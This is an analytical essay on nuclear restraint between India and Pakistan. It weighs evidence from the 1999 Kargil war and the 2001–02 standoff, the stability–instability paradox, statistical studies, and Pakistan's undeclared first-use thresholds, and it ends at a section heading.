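The claim that Kargil nearly became a nuclear war rests largely on Riedel, who took notes for Clinton at Blair House. By his account, the CIA's daily brief for the president reported on the morning of 4 July that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for deployment and possible use. Intelligence experts had told Riedel that a strike on Bombay alone would kill between 150,000 and 850,000 people. Clinton raised the matter only when Sharif's aides had left the room. He asked whether Sharif had ordered the missile force to get ready, and whether he realised how crazy that was. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's 2002 report on Riedel's account, Sharif denied giving the order and said he was against it but feared for his life at home. The Indian journalist Rajghatta (2002) quotes from the same account that Sharif "seemed taken aback and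 said only that India was probably doing the same".

American descriptions of the intelligence vary in strength. Riedel wrote in 2002 of "disturbing information" about Pakistan preparing its arsenal, but in 2013 he said Clinton had been told in the brief that Pakistan was "arming its nuclear weapons for use". Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, is more cautious in his memoir. In the extract published by Khaleej Times as *Back from nuclear brink*, he writes that Pakistan "might be preparing" its nuclear forces for deployment, and that more disturbing reports arrived overnight. When a 2009 book reprinted his paper, *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House*, Riedel wrote that Talbott's version was entirely consistent with his own. Their agreement is good evidence of what Washington believed, but it adds little about what Pakistani soldiers were doing, because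 both men served the same president and presumably relied on the same intelligence.

Riedel's 2002 paper did not explain how the Americans had obtained their information or what the preparations were. John Pike, an American defence analyst, suggested to reporters that intelligence agencies might have spotted missile trucks leaving their base at Sargodha. Sood thinks satellites may have photographed activity at Sargodha's air base and at a missile test range.

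Pakistani officials have denied the story. A Pakistani rebuttal of Riedel in South Asian Voices (2024) cites Musharraf's statement that the country's nuclear capability was not yet operational, so using it was out of the question. It says that Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the military's nuclear planning staff, was also dismissive, and that General Malik, India's own army chief, called Riedel's account "highly exaggerated". The rebuttal also suggests that American analysts may have seen missiles on their way to test sites and mistaken this for deployment. In April 1999 Pakistan had tested its Ghauri missile for the second time and its Shaheen-1 for the first, and neither was yet in service.

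That explanation covers only missiles. The same article accepts that both countries had aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which had exploded several devices the year before, could probably have dropped a bomb from a plane, although its air force stayed out of the fighting. Musharraf is also a poor witness, since the intercepted calls contradict his account of who crossed the line. Malik is a better one because, as an Indian general, he had good reason to make Pakistan look reckless, although he may also have disliked the suggestion that Pakistan's bomb had held his army back. In her Stimson Center essay, Tannenwald thinks some Pakistani warheads probably moved towards the border, and the public evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

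Even if the preparations were real, Pakistan may not have intended to strike first. It could have moved its weapons to avoid losing them in an Indian attack. India may also have taken precautions. Ramana and Mian cite the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa, who reported that India activated all three types of its nuclear delivery vehicles and readied some bombs so that crews could fit them at short notice.

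Pakistan's public threats were also ambiguous. On 30 May its foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, warned that Pakistan would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. Mishra called the remark "utterly irresponsible", and two days later a Pakistani spokesman said Ahmad had not meant nuclear weapons. Sood concludes that the threat was aimed at a domestic audience. The quick retraction suggests that the government saw some harm in appearing to threaten nuclear war, though it may have worried about alarming India as much as disapproval abroad.

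### Why India stayed on its side of the line

The political scientist Mario Carranza makes the strongest claim for the norm, arguing in *Deterrence or Taboo?* (2018) that the nuclear taboo, rather than deterrence, explains why neither country used nuclear weapons at Kargil or in their 2002 border standoff. He thinks both countries observed the taboo out of self-interest and will internalise it only if the United States and the other recognised nuclear powers strengthen it worldwide. As part of his case against deterrence, he cites India's private warning that it would escalate. He reasons that if India was ready to widen the war, Pakistan's nuclear arsenal had not deterred it.

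Even Tannenwald rejects this because it dismisses deterrence too easily. She quotes a book by V. K. Sood (not the diplomat Rakesh Sood) and Pravin Sawhney, who report that Vajpayee seriously considered the possibility of a Pakistani nuclear strike if India escalated. She adds that India accepted heavy losses on the peaks rather than fight elsewhere. In 1965 and 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons, India had been much less reluctant to invade Pakistan.

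The comparison with the earlier wars is persuasive, but more had changed by 1999 than Pakistan's acquisition of the bomb. India was also under American sanctions for its nuclear tests and was trying to win acceptance as a nuclear power. Mishra's warning is weaker evidence than Carranza's argument requires. India never carried it out, and Mishra delivered it to an American official, so he may have meant it mainly to get Washington to press Pakistan.

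Much of this argument concerns why India kept the war small and conventional, but Carranza set out to explain why nobody used a nuclear weapon. A taboo on nuclear weapons does not forbid sending an infantry division across the Line of Control. Fear of Pakistan's bomb might well discourage that, and the Indian accounts suggest that it did, at least in part. The most likely reason India did not use a nuclear weapon is that it had no use for one. Its targets were scattered posts on mountains that it regarded as its own, and its army was retaking them by conventional means.

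The evidence about reputation has the same weakness. Tannenwald quotes Sumit Ganguly and Paul Kapur, who report that Indian officials said India stayed behind the line "mainly out of concern for world opinion" and to keep the moral high ground. These officials were explaining why India had not crossed a military boundary. Pakistan had invaded, and India did not want to lose the sympathy it had as the victim.

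Nuclear weapons contributed to India's restraint indirectly. The Americans who warned Indian diplomats against crossing the Line of Control were nervous about a confrontation between two new nuclear powers. India wanted their support, so their fear of nuclear war gave it a reason to limit a conventional one. This is close to instrumental observance, except that India gave up an invasion rather than a nuclear strike. The restraint benefited India. Riedel thought the war's most important strategic result was its effect on relations between India and the United States, which improved quickly once Clinton had refused to reward Pakistan.

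Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001) likewise concluded, in a study for the American research institute RAND, that India's wish to look like a responsible nuclear state was "an important brake" on its response to provocation. They did the study quickly at the US government's request and deliberately used none of its documents, so they did not check Indian explanations against what US officials knew. Officials explaining their own restraint after a victory are also likely to choose flattering reasons.

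Some Indian leaders have said that they would have crossed the Line of Control if the army had needed to. They never had to decide, because by July the army was regaining ground without crossing it. India may also have been less able to invade than its warnings implied. The article in South Asian Voices notes that India's ammunition ran low, and Musharraf says he told Pakistan's cabinet on 2 July that India had moved too many troops into Kashmir to launch an all-out offensive. Malik later wrote that there was space for conventional war below the nuclear threshold, but that India had to exploit it carefully (quoted in The Wire's *Kargil @ 25*). Pakistan's arsenal seems to have made him cautious but still willing to act.

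Malik's wartime letter to his commanders bears more directly on nuclear use. According to Lieutenant General Vijai Oberai, then the army's vice-chief, Malik wrote that nuclear weapons "will not be used in war-fighting". The letter is better evidence than any of India's public statements during the war because it was confidential, which left Malik no foreign audience to impress, and because he stated the point as a settled rule without weighing what a nuclear strike might achieve at Kargil.

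The letter is still limited evidence. The wording comes from Oberai's memory, and the sentence he quotes contains no moral reason for the rule. Malik also gave up nothing by following it, since civilians controlled the weapons and his army could win without them. The letter suggests that the army's leadership had accepted the no-first-use policy within about a year of Vajpayee's pledge, but it does not show whether the army would have wanted to keep that policy in a war it was losing.

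### Why Pakistan gave up without using the bomb

Pakistan lost and withdrew without using a nuclear weapon. How strongly this suggests restraint depends on what Pakistan was losing and why it gave up.

Musharraf insists that the army was not losing. He writes that by 4 July the Indians had cleared only a few outposts in three of the five sectors, that his troops could have held the rest, and that he told Sharif so whenever the prime minister asked whether to accept a ceasefire. A commentary for the Foreign Policy Association argues instead that India's counterattacks had made defeat almost certain before Sharif left for Washington. Pakistan's cover story had made its position worse, because the government had claimed that the intruders were militants over whom it had little control and so could hardly send the army openly to rescue them.

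On either view, Sharif had strong political reasons to withdraw. His country was isolated, its access to international loans was in doubt, and Clinton was threatening to blame it publicly. According to Dawn, Riedel later said that Sharif "wanted desperately" to find a way out of Kargil "with some cover". Ramana and Mian think Clinton's disclosure about the missiles also unnerved him. If so, the danger of nuclear war helped end the fighting by frightening a prime minister who may have had no control over the weapons.

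One private remark by Sharif is on record. According to the passage from Talbott's memoir in Outlook India's *Excerpts*, when Clinton began to describe what would happen if even one bomb were used, Sharif finished his sentence, saying it would be a catastrophe. But Sharif was speaking to a president whose help he needed, and he was talking about the consequences of nuclear use rather than whether it was wrong. And if the American account is correct, his army was preparing the weapons without his knowledge, so his view of them would not have restrained it.

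The generals' views are harder to establish. Musharraf writes that on 2 July he briefed the cabinet's defence committee about everything India might do on land, at sea and in the air, but his summary does not mention nuclear weapons. Perhaps nobody raised them, or Musharraf, who was president when he published his account, thought it unwise to reveal what was said.

Pakistan's defeat probably does not test the norm at all. Pakistan stood to lose some mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which it denied holding. Its own territory was not at risk, because Vajpayee had kept the Indian army out of it. A nuclear strike to save those positions would have invited Indian retaliation against Pakistani cities, and a strike on the slopes themselves would also have endangered Pakistan's own soldiers. These two dangers are enough to explain its restraint without any norm. Kidwai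 said in 2002 that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its survival as a state were in question. Kargil never threatened that, although Pakistan lost several hundred soldiers and its defeat contributed to the fall of its elected government.

The norm would have been seriously tested if India had carried out its threat to widen the war. According to Riedel, Berger advised Clinton that Pakistan would then probably lose and "inevitably turn to its nuclear arsenal". Clinton's advisers therefore assumed that neither the taboo nor fear of Indian retaliation would restrain Pakistan once it was losing a war on its own territory.

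## The stability–instability paradox

Kargil challenged the expectation that nuclear weapons would stop India and Pakistan from fighting. Strategists already had an explanation, the stability–instability paradox. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, found that scholars almost unanimously attributed the violence to this paradox but agreed much less on how it worked. Some wrote that nuclear weapons had made small wars possible because nuclear war was so unlikely, while others wrote that fear of nuclear war made them possible. A stronger tradition of non-use could bring more Pakistani attacks if the first group is right, or fewer if the second is.

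### The Cold War argument

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the argument in a 1965 essay, and Robert Jervis developed it in his 1984 book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. If two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for both, so neither can convincingly threaten to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. Their arsenals still deter a nuclear attack but do much less to deter a conventional one, so a state that expects to win a conventional war has less reason to avoid it. Snyder concluded that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance" (quoted in *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith's 2021 test of the theory).

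Snyder and Jervis had Europe in mind. According to Kapur, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955, while the Soviet Union had about 30 in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more in its western territory. The United States might have fought a nuclear war to defend itself, but few people could be sure it would accept the destruction of its own cities to save France or West Germany.

The United States responded by deliberately making nuclear war more likely if the Soviet Union attacked. It stationed troops in Europe as a tripwire and placed short-range nuclear weapons where NATO would have to fire them or lose them to an invading army. It also planned limited nuclear strikes, which a president would be more likely to order than an all-out attack. Kapur thinks these measures worked, since the Soviet Union never invaded. That is hard to establish because nobody knows whether Soviet leaders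 wanted to invade, and later research questioned whether their conventional advantage was as large as NATO believed.

Jervis himself doubted that a stable nuclear balance would lead to more conventional war. He argued that an attacker could never be sure that "the situation would remain under control". If so, even a stable balance leaves some danger of nuclear escalation, and a small danger may be enough to deter an attack.

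### Kapur's objection

Kapur accepts Snyder's logic for Europe but argues that the opposite holds in South Asia. In Europe, the Soviet Union, which NATO feared would seize territory, also had the stronger conventional forces. In South Asia, Pakistan wants to change the border in Kashmir, but India is stronger. If both countries thought nuclear escalation very unlikely, India could answer a Pakistani incursion with its whole army, so Pakistan would be foolish to attack.

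Pakistan could fight on roughly equal terms for the first few weeks of a war, because India keeps much of its army far from the border. After that, India's larger forces would give it the advantage. Kapur, using figures from the early 2000s, gives India about twice as many combat aircraft as Pakistan and 1.7 times as many tanks. He expects India to have 28 divisions in the field against Pakistan's 21 after about six weeks, and to win decisively over a period of months. Pakistan can therefore risk a limited attack only if something stops India from fighting the longer war. Kapur thinks the danger of a full-scale war turning nuclear stops India. The same danger also draws in foreign governments, which might then press India to negotiate over Kashmir.

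His best evidence comes from interviews he conducted in 2004. Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister when the Kashmir insurgency broke out at the end of the 1980s, told him that army officers had been convinced India "could not resort to conventional war" because of Pakistan's nuclear deterrent. Jalil Jilani, then the foreign ministry's director general for South Asia, said that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand", and that recognizing this had deterred India.

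Bailo and Goldsmith object to Kapur's use of Bhutto in a later article. They point out that a leader who calls the bomb a deterrent has not admitted that it made her country bolder. That is fair for the words they quote, but in the 2004 interview Bhutto went further, saying that Pakistan's ability to ward off an Indian attack "may have led to the conclusion" that a small insurgency could draw the world's attention to Kashmir. Her remark is still guarded, and she made it 15 years afterwards. Jilani's is stronger because he was a serving official describing how the policy worked.

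War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes this explanation and offers a different reading of Kargil. It replies to Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang, who found that the bomb led Pakistan to pursue its existing aims more vigorously for a while but did not give it new ones.

### An illustration with numbers

In this example, which uses invented figures, a weaker state seizes some of a stronger state's border posts. The stronger state must choose between a local counterattack and general war. General war would gain it 10 more than a local counterattack, but the stronger state would lose 1,000 if the war turned nuclear. If the chance of that is *r*, its expected gain from escalating is 10 − 1,000*r*, which is positive only if *r* is below 1 percent.

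| Chance that general war turns nuclear (*r*) | Defender's expected gain from escalating | Defender's best choice | What the attacker faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +9 | General war | Defeat by a stronger army |
| 0.5% | +5 | General war | Defeat by a stronger army |
| 1% | 0 | Either | Uncertain |
| 2% | −10 | Local fight | A battle over the posts |
| 5% | −40 | Local fight | A battle over the posts |

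The attacker is safer when *r* is 2 percent than when it is 0.1 percent, although a general war would then be 20 times as likely to turn nuclear. This is Kapur's point. The same figures also produce Snyder's result if the stronger state wants territory. Its invasion would itself be a general war, so it would invade only if *r* were below 1 percent. A low *r* makes the stronger state more willing to use its full strength, which encourages aggression if that state wants to change the border and deters it if the weaker state does.

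Kapur adds that extreme instability would discourage even small attacks. Suppose the attacker values the posts at 5, would also lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and faces a probability *s* that the raid turns nuclear straight away. The raid is then worthwhile only if *s* is below 0.5 percent. Pakistan's strategy therefore needs a general war to look dangerous and a limited one to look fairly safe, which is hard to arrange when a limited war can become a general one.

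The strategy could fail because no one can measure *r*, so each government acts on its own guess. If the attacker in the example thinks *r* is 2 percent and the defender thinks it is 0.5 percent, the attacker will seize the posts expecting a local fight, but a general war will follow.

More elaborate models reach similar results. In a 2015 model by Robert Powell, which Bailo and Goldsmith use as their guide, a state that brings more force to a fight improves its chance of winning but also raises the chance of nuclear war. The outcome then depends on resolve, which Powell defines as the highest risk of nuclear war that a state would run to prevail. A weak but determined state can benefit because the danger discourages a stronger, less determined opponent from using its full army. Powell thinks this describes Pakistan in Kashmir. In Trager's model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*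 (2024), conventional war is much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This fits what the table suggests about general war, though Kapur is concerned with the smaller attacks that may take place instead.

### Ganguly's more hopeful reading

Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, argues that nuclear weapons have made the region safer by keeping its wars small. He compares Kargil with the war of 1965, when Pakistan also sent infiltrators into Kashmir. Within a week of the outbreak of that war, India attacked across the international border and reached the outskirts of Lahore. It took this risk even though its prime minister was untested, its army was still recovering from its defeat by China in 1962, and Pakistan had better aircraft, supplied by the United States. In 1999 India was much stronger and had at least two strike corps ready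 in Punjab, yet it kept the war to the Kargil area. Ganguly infers that fear of nuclear escalation restrained it.

Ganguly rejects the idea that India was courting world opinion, since its government faced an election and an angry public. This argument is weaker than his comparison with 1965, because sanctions had given India a reason to want foreign sympathy. Bailo and Goldsmith compare Ganguly's account with a contrary one by Kapur and conclude that the available evidence cannot settle the disagreement.

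Ganguly's reply to Kapur is more persuasive. He agrees that Pakistan provoked India more often as its arsenal grew, and that the bomb may have emboldened its leaders. But Pakistan gained its nuclear capability at about the same time as the Soviet Union left Afghanistan, which freed fighters and weapons for use elsewhere, and Kashmiris rose against Indian misrule, which gave Pakistan a rebellion to support. Pakistan might have backed the insurgents even without a bomb. The argument applies less well to Kargil, where Pakistan used its own soldiers and started the fighting without a Kashmiri uprising forcing it to.

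Ganguly and Kapur disagree less about nuclear danger than their conclusions suggest. Both think that fear of escalation has discouraged India from invading Pakistan. Ganguly emphasises that this fear may have prevented large wars, while Kapur emphasises that it made it safer for Pakistan to launch smaller attacks.

Kapur's theory would also hold if India's restraint had other causes. New Paradigms Forum's *South Asian Stability & Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a review of the book in which the two men debate, reports Kapur's view that the crises ended for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. If so, Pakistan overestimated how much its arsenal protected it, but its belief in that protection could still have encouraged it to attack.

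### What the statistical studies found

Several political scientists have looked for the paradox in data on many countries. Most compare pairs of states year by year to see whether two nuclear states fight more or less than other pairs do.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, ran regressions on every pair of states in the international system. When only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars became more likely. When both had them, the odds of war fell steeply but the two took more risks in lesser disputes, as the paradox predicts. The estimated effect on war was implausibly large, with two nuclear states some 2.7 million times less likely to fight one. A few dozen pairs of nuclear states cannot support such a precise number, because a regression can produce an estimate of nearly any size when a small group contains almost no wars.

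Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question using methods they considered more appropriate and accounting for each pair's earlier conflicts, and the pattern disappeared. Pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war, and they were neither more nor less likely to have low-level conflict. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, which Bell and Miller attribute to nuclear states expanding their interests.

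Studies of nuclear states in general are only indirect evidence on the paradox. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that states that had recently acquired the bomb were more likely to answer military challenges and to have their own challenges answered, but that the effect reversed over time. This would fit Panda and Narang's finding that Pakistan was bolder only for a while. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) re-examined the statistical evidence with more allowance for differences between pairs of states, and found that the deterrent effect was robust but the emboldening effect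 was fragile.

Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that any comparison of all pairs can test the theory. Their data cover 167 countries from 1954 to 2010 and contain 13,813 pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons and 44 in which both did. Most non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had nothing to fight about, so almost any pair of rivals looks warlike by comparison. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, and these included allies such as Britain and France. India and Pakistan account for about 2 percent of the years in which both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, but more than a quarter of the conflict recorded in those years. A result for "nuclear states" therefore largely reflects these two. A finding about war is even less reliable, because it may depend on whether Kargil reached the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

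To get round this problem, they used a method called synthetic control. For each nuclear pair, they built a weighted mix of other pairs whose conflicts had followed a similar course before both states in the nuclear pair had the bomb. They then compared the nuclear pair with this mix from then on.

| Pair | Year both had the bomb | Conflict afterwards, compared with the twin |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
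| China and India | 1988 | About the same, close to zero |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower, on four years of data |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox, and Bailo and Goldsmith hesitate to count even them as clear support, since scholars chose to study this pair because it seemed to fit. The comparison uses 1990 as its dividing line, just after the Kashmir insurgency began and the Soviet army left Afghanistan, so the method cannot separate the effect of the bomb from the effects of the changes that Ganguly lists. More than half of the artificial twin consists of Egypt and Israel, which had made peace in 1979, so the twin may understate how much India and Pakistan would have fought without nuclear weapons.

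The results also cannot show whether Snyder or Kapur is right, since both would expect India and Pakistan to fight more after acquiring the bomb. A better test would need to measure how likely each government thought nuclear escalation was, and studies that record only who possesses the weapons do not attempt this. *Posturing for Peace* (Narang 2009) argues that what a state plans to do with its weapons affects stability more than possession does. In 1998 Pakistan moved from a posture meant to draw in an outside power to one that threatens nuclear first use against a conventional attack. A dataset that simply counts Pakistan as a nuclear state from 1990 does not record this change.

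### Deadly clashes since 1969

The best-known clashes are listed below. Max Margulies and Patrick Sullivan, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute after the May 2025 ceasefire, named all of them except the 2016 raid.

| Year | States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Soviet Union and China | A short, bloody border war |
| 1999 | India and Pakistan | The Kargil war |
| 2016 | India and Pakistan | An Indian raid across the Line of Control after an attack on an army camp |
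| 2019 | India and Pakistan | Air strikes after a suicide bombing in Kashmir |
| 2020–21 | China and India | Border skirmishes in the Himalayas, with deaths on both sides |
| 2025 | India and Pakistan | Their most serious fighting since Kargil |

Sood also counts 2001–02 and 2008 as military crises between India and Pakistan, but India did not attack in either. North Korea's 2010 attacks are missing because they were against South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons.

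All six clashes took place between neighbours with a disputed border, and four involved the same two countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of border disputes from that of nuclear weapons. China and India have fought rarely and on a small scale, which the original paradox does not explain. Both have pledged no first use, so nuclear escalation should seem less likely between them than between any other nuclear rivals, and on Snyder's reasoning they should feel free to fight. Bailo and Goldsmith suggest that neither cares enough about the border to risk much for it, which again makes the stakes more important than the nuclear balance.

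### What this means for the norm

In either version of the paradox, leaders' willingness to fight depends on how likely they think nuclear use is. A long record of non-use can lower that estimate, as can a belief that the other side thinks nuclear use is wrong. The record may reinforce restraint, as Paul argues, but each crisis that ends without nuclear use may also persuade leaders that the next one will be safe. Margulies and Sullivan welcomed the 2025 ceasefire as an apparent "validation of the stability-instability paradox" and thought it justified some relief, but a planner could conclude from the same outcome that it is possible to go further next time.

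Something like this happened in India after Kargil. Malik told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way": if Pakistan could fight a limited war without setting off a nuclear one, so could India. A senior Indian officer said many policymakers had come to believe Pakistan "will not use nuclear weapons until it is half gone". In the example's terms, Indian estimates of *r* had fallen. India began to threaten limited war in response to attacks from Pakistani soil. Kapur regards this as an improvement because Pakistan later reduced its support for militants, although he accepts that foreign pressure and other factors also contributed.

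Pakistan might disbelieve the threat and attack again. If general war has a 0.5 percent chance of turning nuclear, a defender who escalates because the odds look good takes a risk that a more frightened defender would have avoided. In *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, Krepon was especially concerned that India and Pakistan would misjudge each other in this way and stumble into a full-scale war.

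The taboo itself seems to have contributed little to India's new confidence. Malik was drawing on the record of non-use. George Fernandes, the defence minister, relied on deterrence, telling Kapur he thought Pakistan would hold back because Indian retaliation might wipe it out. Neither man suggested that Pakistani generals thought using the bomb would be wrong. The evidence that confidence encourages fighting therefore bears on the tradition of non-use and on deterrence, but hardly at all on moral belief.

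The paradox also gives a weaker state a reason to resist the norm. If India became certain that Pakistan would never use nuclear weapons first, Pakistan's arsenal would no longer protect it from an Indian invasion, whether or not Pakistan had provoked one. The United States faced the same problem in Europe and maintained its threat of first use there throughout the Cold War. A Pakistani government could privately find nuclear use abhorrent and still have good reason to make India doubt that it did.

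## Pakistan's first-use policy, from the 2001–02 standoff to battlefield weapons

Pakistan rejected India's proposal for a joint no-first-use agreement and has pledged restraint only towards states without nuclear weapons. In May 2024, Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, the former head of the military's nuclear planning staff, told an Islamabad seminar that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy", and repeated it for emphasis (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, 2025). But Pakistani leaders have also called the bomb a last resort since at least 2002, and Tannenwald accepts that the taboo may permit nuclear use as a last resort. Whether the norm restrains Pakistan at all therefore depends largely on what its generals mean by "last resort".

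Pakistan has never published a doctrine that states when it would use nuclear weapons first. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), officials defend this ambiguity by arguing that an enemy who knew Pakistan's thresholds could exploit the gaps between them. The evidence about its policy consists mostly of interviews, remarks by retired officers and the weapons themselves. Some of the most useful interviews date from the 2001–02 standoff with India.

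### The 2001–02 standoff

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament in New Delhi. India blamed Pakistan and militant groups based there, demanded that Pakistan hand over suspects, and began a mobilisation of nearly 800,000 troops. Pakistan's army is based closer to the border and was in position first. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, cite reports that India planned several thrusts across the Line of Control and called off a commando raid in January.

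The danger returned on 14 May 2002, when an attack on a bus and an army camp at Kaluchak, in Indian-held Jammu, killed 31 people, including soldiers' relatives. Late that month Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days. India did not attack, and in October it began moving its troops away from the border.

During these ten months the two governments hardly spoke. India had recalled its ambassador, and the hotline between the two armies' operations directors was out of use. Almost every message went through the press or Washington, so a threat meant for one audience reached the others too.

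Yusuf and Zeb describe Pakistan's nuclear signals as "noise". They argue that Pakistan wanted to warn India and the United States and was not preparing to use the weapons. Pakistan kept its warheads and missiles several steps away from launch, and Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that it began those steps. They also point out that on 1 January 2002, while their armies faced each other, India and Pakistan exchanged their annual lists of nuclear facilities as usual.

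Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he knows the system well and has a reason to present it as responsible. He and Zeb do mention unconfirmed reports of missile movements and unusual activity at nuclear sites after the Kaluchak attack. Pakistan keeps almost everything about its arsenal secret, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Kidwai's four thresholds

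In January 2002 Kidwai received two visiting Italian scientists and told them when Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. Their account, by Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*, is still the main source for Pakistan's thresholds. Kidwai said that the weapons were aimed solely at India and that Pakistan would use them only if its "very existence" as a state were at stake. He gave four cases:

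- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of its land or air forces.
- India strangles its economy.
- India pushes it into political destabilisation or large-scale internal subversion.

The visitors warned that the passages they put in quotation marks conveyed the meaning of what they heard, but perhaps not the exact words, so it would be a mistake to read much into a phrase such as "a large part".

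Some Western governments feared that Pakistan would use the bomb early in a war, and Yusuf and Zeb think Kidwai meant to reassure them that only a catastrophe would lead it to do so. The visitors were less comforted and asked whether the conditions were too broad and too vague. Kidwai replied that rational leaders on both sides would stay away from the threshold. Nobody discussed what Indian retaliation would do to Pakistan. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini compared the policy to a local "doomsday machine", a device that keeps the peace by making any serious aggression suicidal for everyone.

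The economic and political thresholds fit the idea of a last resort least well, because India could cross them without invading. Later in the crisis, when an Indian minister suggested scrapping the treaty that guarantees most of Pakistan's river water, Pakistan reminded India of its "economic strangulation" threshold. Losing that water could ruin Pakistan, but responding with nuclear weapons would still be first use by any definition of the taboo.

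### Powell's call and Musharraf's sleepless nights

By 2002 Musharraf was president as well as army chief. In April he told a German magazine that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only as a last resort, if it faced being "wiped off the map". Yusuf and Zeb quote the interview as a sign of prudence. Tannenwald's Stimson Center essay cites a British newspaper report from the same week, headlined "Musharraf Ready to Use Nuclear Arms", as a threat. His words support both readings because he limited nuclear use to an extreme case but also promised it in that case. In late May and early June, Pakistan's ambassadors in Washington and at the United Nations said their country did not have a no-first-use policy.

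In late May Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, telephoned Musharraf. By Powell's account, he called the talk of nuclear weapons "unthinkable", reminded Musharraf that nobody had used one since 1945, and told him to "stop scaring everyone". Musharraf apparently answered, "I know that." On 2 June Musharraf said publicly that no sane individual could even think of nuclear war.

Few documented conversations show the tradition's influence so directly. The US secretary of state cited the record of non-use to Musharraf, who accepted the point. But Musharraf gave up nothing by agreeing, and he was speaking to the government whose help he most needed. The exchange shows that he knew the norm and knew that others expected him to respect it.

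In a 2017 interview, Musharraf said that he had thought about a nuclear strike on India during the standoff, and that the prospect of Indian retaliation had stopped him. He described lying awake on many nights, wondering whether he could or would deploy the weapons. If he remembered correctly, deterrence held him back, and he did not mention the norm that Powell had invoked. The sleepless nights suggest that the decision troubled him, but he may have been worried about the destruction of Pakistan's cities, the morality of using the weapons, or both.

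The interview is weaker evidence than minutes from 2002 would be, because Musharraf was speaking fifteen years later and a retired general may prefer to be remembered as calculating. Still, he had no obvious reason to invent the claim that he had considered a nuclear strike, which contradicts his public statements at the time. The claim also suggests that "noise" is an incomplete description of the crisis, at least of Musharraf's own thinking.

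Both sides spoke more boldly after the danger had passed. On 30 December 2002 Musharraf said that if Indian troops had moved a single step across the border or the Line of Control, the war would not have been conventional. India's defence minister, George Fernandes, replied that India could survive "a bomb or two or more", but that after its response "there will be no Pakistan". Yusuf and Zeb attribute both remarks to grandstanding for voters at home and to setting expectations for the next crisis.

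### Threats meant for Washington

Tannenwald thinks Musharraf's threats in 2002 were probably catalytic. A catalytic threat is a nuclear threat made mainly to get an outside power, usually the United States, to stop a crisis. The weaker state makes nuclear war look possible, the alarmed outside power presses the stronger state to hold back, and the weaker state avoids a war it might have lost.

Yusuf and Zeb's account of the standoff fits this pattern. They rank the United States as Pakistan's most important audience, ahead of India and the Pakistani public. American forces in Afghanistan depended on Pakistani air bases and supply routes, and Pakistani officials kept reminding Washington that soldiers facing India could not help there. Powell assured Pakistan as early as December 2001 that India would not attack, and in return Pakistan cracked down on militants. India also tried to influence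 Washington, mobilising partly to frighten the Americans into putting pressure on Pakistan.

Pakistan can draw in outsiders by hinting at nuclear use only if they care whether anyone uses a nuclear weapon. Tannenwald points out that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not directly threaten the United States. In her view, American leaders care because nuclear use anywhere would end the tradition, could make later use seem normal, and would probably kill enormous numbers of people. If they saw the bomb as just a larger explosive, they would send envoys no faster after a Pakistani nuclear hint than they do in an ordinary border war.

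She goes further and writes that the strategy depends on outside leaders believing nuclear use would be wrong, which seems too strong. The Bush administration was fighting a war in neighboring Afghanistan, which was reason enough to want calm, and a government can fear the precedent of nuclear use for purely selfish reasons. Catalytic threats can work only if outsiders value the record of non-use, whatever their motive.

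Pakistan can exploit the norm in this way without sharing it. The strategy does give Pakistan a practical reason to preserve the record of non-use, because the threat is useful only until it is carried out. A government that had used the bomb could still alarm the world, but it would have lost much of the sympathy that brought mediators to its side.

The strategy also needs a willing mediator. Rizwana Abbasi, a Pakistani scholar, wrote in South Asian Voices in 2016 that American mediation had preserved the taboo in the region and might not always be available. Sannia Abdullah, also a Pakistani scholar, wrote there in 2021 that Pakistan had less reason to listen to Washington once American aid had dried up and American troops were leaving Afghanistan. Kidwai was more confident, and Abdullah quotes him as saying that Pakistan's nuclear policy "brings the international community rushing into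 South Asia".

### Full-spectrum deterrence and the Nasr missile

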